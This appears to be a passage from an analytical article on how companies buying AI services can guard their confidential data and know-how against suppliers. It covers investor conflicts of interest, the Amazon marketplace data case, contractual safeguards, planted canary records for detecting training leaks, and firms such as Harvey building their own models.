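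The insurer can run its own evaluation set on two rival models once a year and compare the scores and prices, so it doesn't have to guess at anyone's motives.

### Owners and consultants on both sides

Some private equity firms own both a client and part of its supplier. Suppose such a firm owns 60% of the insurer and 20% of the supplier. The supplier charges $2m for the claims system and makes a $0.4m profit on it. Another supplier would do equally good work for $1.7m.

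| Effect of choosing the firm's own supplier | Gain or loss for the firm |
|---|---|
| The insurer pays $0.3m more | 60% × $0.3m = $0.18m loss |
| The supplier earns $0.4m | 20% × $0.4m = $0.08m gain |
| The supplier becomes worth $10m more, if buyers value it at five times yearly fees | 20% × $10m = $2m gain |

If only profit mattered, the firm should choose the cheaper supplier. But it may prefer to pay more if it hopes to sell its share of a fast-growing supplier. The insurer's other shareholders would bear $120,000 of the extra cost and gain nothing. To protect them, directors with no stake in the supplier could make the choice after getting at least one outside bid.

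No public case shows an investor forcing a poor choice on a client, but such ties are common. Aspiring for Intelligence points out that Goldman Sachs backs both labs' ventures. CRN reports that Apollo Global Management backs Ode and that Apollo's funds own Trace3, an integrator and Anthropic partner. A company comparing bids from Ode and Trace3 could therefore be comparing two of Apollo's investments.

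Consultancies have conflicts of interest too. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in OpenAI's DeployCo, which may take work from them. Aspiring for Intelligence suggests they wanted early access to models and a role in installing them. Google Cloud is also supporting partners, including McKinsey, with $750m to install its AI agents. An insurer that hires a consultancy to choose a supplier should ask the consultancy which labs it owns a share of and which ones pay it.

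### The Amazon precedent

European regulators have dealt with a similar conflict at Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there. In November 2020, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business used those sellers' private data, such as their orders, revenue and visitor numbers. A seller might spend a year finding out that a certain kettle sells well, and Amazon could then see the figures and offer a similar one.

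Amazon disagreed but settled in December 2022, and the Commission did not find that it had broken the law. Amazon promised that for five years neither its employees nor its automated tools would use sellers' private data in its competing retail business. An independent trustee monitors whether Amazon keeps this promise. If Amazon breaks it, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover without first proving the original case.

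A lab could make the same promise to startups and keep their usage figures away from the teams that plan its products. An internal rule alone might not be enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Amazon employees had used sellers' data to develop own-brand goods, although company policy forbade it.

But the comparison fails in several ways. The Commission's case depended on its view that Amazon dominated marketplace services in France and Germany, whereas no AI lab is clearly dominant. In April 2026, 34.4% of the businesses in Ramp's index used Anthropic and 32.3% used OpenAI. Marketplace sellers also needed Amazon to reach its shoppers, while the insurer and even Harvey find their own customers. Finally, Amazon's advantage came from figures in a database, which a company can stop its retail staff from seeing, but a lab can't stop an engineer from remembering a conversation with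 a clerk.

### The labs' reply

Labs have a commercial reason not to misuse clients' secrets. Suppose a lab could earn $3m by providing other insurers with a product built on one insurer's secret, but would lose 20 insurance clients if the misuse were discovered. If each client is worth $1.08m in model use, the lab would lose $21.6m, so misuse would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 3 / 21.6, or about 14%. The fear of losing clients therefore deters misuse that clients are likely to discover, but does little to stop an engineer from quietly applying an idea elsewhere.

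Clients have also won concessions. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for business data along with its new models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the package as an effort to keep customers. Contracts also limit training and the disclosure of secrets, though they can't erase what people remember.

Because Ode is a standalone company, it can keep client records that Anthropic never sees. But some Anthropic engineers work on its team, and a client could ask which of them will return to Anthropic, and when. OpenAI describes DeployCo as an "extension of OpenAI" and doesn't claim the same separation.

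Labs can also argue that clients gain from each other. If the model stops confusing dates on handwritten forms, every insurer benefits, including the one whose forms revealed the weakness. But an insurer with poor methods gains a great deal from a tool that reflects other firms' experience, while the best insurer in the market gains least and may lose its lead.

Startups get a similar argument. An OpenAI executive called the company a "catalyst" for them, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI “catalyst” for startups, says European executive, amid startup application layer concerns* (2026). Mandal and Sinha also think that labs won't absorb one company's procedures, such as a bank's steps for replacing a lost card, because these don't carry over to other companies. That should reassure the insurer about its storm code, but it is less reassuring for a startup whose whole product is useful to thousands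 of law firms.

### What each safeguard prevents and costs

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, which sets rules for its subcontractors, is a useful model for clients. A subcontractor's engineers can't do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's approval, but the staffing rules don't stop them from working for two competing insurers. Client data must stay in systems the client manages unless the client agrees otherwise in writing. The subcontractor must log sensitive actions under a named person or approved account and keep security logs for at least a year.

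OpenAI holds most of the rights to enforce these rules. It can inspect the subcontractor during the contract and for a year afterwards. The subcontractor must report a security incident to OpenAI within 24 hours, but may tell the client only if OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. The insurer should therefore ask OpenAI for its own right to inspect and a deadline for being told about security incidents.

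| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for rival clients | Engineers taking ideas straight to a competitor | Lessons that pass through managers or researchers | Lost reuse |
| Access logs that the client holds | Unnoticed copying of files | Memory, and misuse of files engineers may open | Storage and someone to read the logs |
| Work inside the client's systems | Bulk copies on the supplier's computers | Handwritten notes, and prompts sent to the lab's model | Slower set-up and fewer tools |
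| Outside audit | False statements about access or training | Ideas, and records that the lab has reworded | Fees, and a lab willing to open its files |
| A model the client tunes and holds | Use of corrections in other models, and sudden loss of access | Leaks by anyone who helps with the tuning | Engineers, computing and repeated tuning |
| Payment for data | Use without compensation | Any harm from the use itself | Negotiation, with privacy duties unchanged |

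If a separate team had to build the second insurer's system from scratch, the supplier would lose the $320,000 it saves by reusing parts, and would probably want the first insurer to cover that loss. That is a lot to pay to protect a method of merging duplicates, while keeping the pricing method out of the project costs almost nothing.

Clients should be careful about accepting payment for the use of their work in training, because the other safeguards are meant to prevent that use. If the resulting model would help the insurer's competitors, the insurer should ask for much more than the market price of a practice task.

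### Testing for leaks with planted records

A client can also plant invented records, known as canaries, and later check whether a new model has learned them. The insurer could do it like this:

1. It invents 40 repair firms and gives each a random code from 0 to 9.
2. It picks 20 firms at random and puts them in a folder that the supplier can open but doesn't need. It shows the other 20 to nobody.
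3. After the lab releases a new model, the insurer asks it several times for each firm's code and records the most frequent answer.
4. It compares the two groups. Guessing should get about 2 of 20 right in each.

If the model got 8 of the 20 planted codes right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because guessing does that well only about once in 2,400 tests. The insurer could put different firms in the code repository, the project documents and the prompts to find out which route the records took. A correct answer still wouldn't prove a breach of contract, because a clerk might have sent the records to the lab in a bug report, or a thief might have put them online.

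A failed search for leaks proves much less. Models memorise text far more reliably when they see it many times, and a planted record may appear only once. The lab may filter out random codes, or reword the insurer's files before training. It may not yet have released the model it trained on them. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab trained on its records, and that the test would detect such training 20% of the time. After a negative result, the chance is still:

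(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2%

Repeating each record a hundred times would make the test more sensitive, but labs often remove duplicates before training. A plausible invented rule would survive rewording better than a code, but an engineer might build it into the claims system. Planted records also can't show whether an engineer used a lesson from the project at another insurer, or whether a lab tested a model on the client's files without training on them.

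### How much clients worry

Since clients can't easily check for leaks, some executives tell them to assume that leaks happen. In July 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that companies pay for AI twice, with money and with the knowledge they reveal. *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella* (poppastring) quotes him contrasting this with older software such as Word, from which Microsoft learned nothing about the contracts its customers wrote. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said business clients were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers.

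Nolan points out that both men sell the software they recommend, which lets a company keep control of its data and switch models. Their claims about clients' feelings are therefore weak evidence. The Next Web also reports that firms are wary after a revolt over customer data at HubSpot, the marketing-software company.

Buying decisions are better evidence, but they have several causes. Open models, which anyone can download and run, account for 29% of the traffic through a service run by the software company Vercel. Some of that is due to price and to fear of losing access, which grew after the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5. But the share of businesses using Anthropic quadrupled in the year to April. Many clients may worry about their suppliers and still find the models too useful to refuse.

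### Clients that train their own models

Harvey has gone further than most by releasing its own legal model, Tenet, in August. Tenet is built on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, it is meant to replace models from OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors. Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and grade the answers, so it didn't have to train on law firms' confidential files.

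Cost was at least as pressing as independence. Constantin cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June, so it was spending $1.50 to deliver each dollar of sales. The margin turned positive again after Tenet and other changes. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, now sends 80% of queries to its own models, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis is building its own model.

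A smaller model trained on a client's own judgements can do that client's work better than the best general models. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater reported that the best general models scored about 50% on six document tasks, and less than 80% with instructions from its experts. An open model it trained on its experts' answers scored 84.7%, at about a fourteenth of the running cost. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* describes gains of 10 to 30 percentage points on other narrow tasks, though these are examples people told its author about.

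The advantage may not last. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that general models from four labs overtook Harvey's earlier custom model on Harvey's own benchmark. Sequoia's *Own Your Intelligence* argues that training is a better bet now because open models start much closer to the frontier. Sequoia invests in both Harvey and Ode, but it still considers the labs' models the right choice for many tasks. Anthropic made a similar point in a slide for investors, which said that Harvey needs Anthropic's Opus model for the hardest work. Owning a model also doesn't remove every supplier, since Moonshot's licence requires some larger businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

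Running its own model would not yet save the insurer money. If that model cost a fourteenth as much to run, the insurer would save about $557,000 of its $600,000 bill, but two engineers to maintain it would cost $800,000 at the rate assumed for the lab's engineers. The bill would have to reach about $860,000 for the savings to cover their pay, and more to cover training and a stronger model for difficult claims as well. Until then, the insurer can rent the model and keep control of the corrected forms, the evaluation set and the harness.
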